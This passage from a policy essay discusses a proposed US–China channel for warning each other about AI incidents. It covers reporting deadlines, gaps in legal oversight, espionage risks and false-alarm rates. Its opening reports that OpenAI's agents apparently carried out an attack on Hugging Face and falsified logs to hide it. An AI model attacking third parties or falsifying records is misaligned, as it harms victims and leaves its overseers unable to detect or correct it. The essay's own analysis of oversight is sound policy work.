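The invented company noticed its mistake within hours, but a real one might not. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier, and the agents had falsified logs to try to hide their activity. The right to ask a question helps when the victim learns of an attack before the company responsible does, as may happen, but it doesn't help if the other government's companies look and find nothing.

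American officials also have no general power to make companies investigate. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin write in Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* that no US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies does not require it either. The Chinese government has more power over companies, but several agencies share oversight, and many of the best technical experts work at institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. The eighth term would therefore require real changes in both countries, including an act of Congress or a binding rule in the United States. Open-weight models are a further gap, because a developer may not know who is running its model or where.

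Companies would still fear blame under the seventh term, because it restrains the two governments but would not stop patients' families from suing or newspapers from identifying the company. A company's lawyers might advise it to wait until it was certain before reporting an incident. The two-hour deadline would then mean little, since it starts only when the government learns of the incident, so the domestic law would need its own deadline for companies to report.

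A warning can also be useful to spies. In the example, China would learn from the exchange how quickly the American office can reach its companies, and the United States would learn how Chinese engineers trace an intrusion. Either government could also ask about invented incidents to see what the other knew. This risk is also why the draft does not require a country to report the theft of a model before it causes harm, although Elmgren and Koh want the channel to cover theft by third parties. Telling a rival that a stolen frontier model is circulating might prompt its intelligence service to look for a copy.

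False alarms could lead officials to ignore warnings even if both sides were honest. Suppose 1,000 suspicious events reach the American office in a year and only five are real incidents that affect China. If the staff recognise four of the five and wrongly flag 2 percent of the rest, they will send 24 warnings, 20 of them false. Checking each event for another six hours might remove 15 of the false alarms, but it would have delayed the instructions for removing the program in Chengdu from hour 8 to hour 14, and the hospitals would probably have taken about six hours longer to recover. The office could instead send the first message at once, marked as unconfirmed, and withdraw it if the event turned out to be harmless. That would work only if Chinese officials had seen enough withdrawn warnings not to treat each one as a trick.
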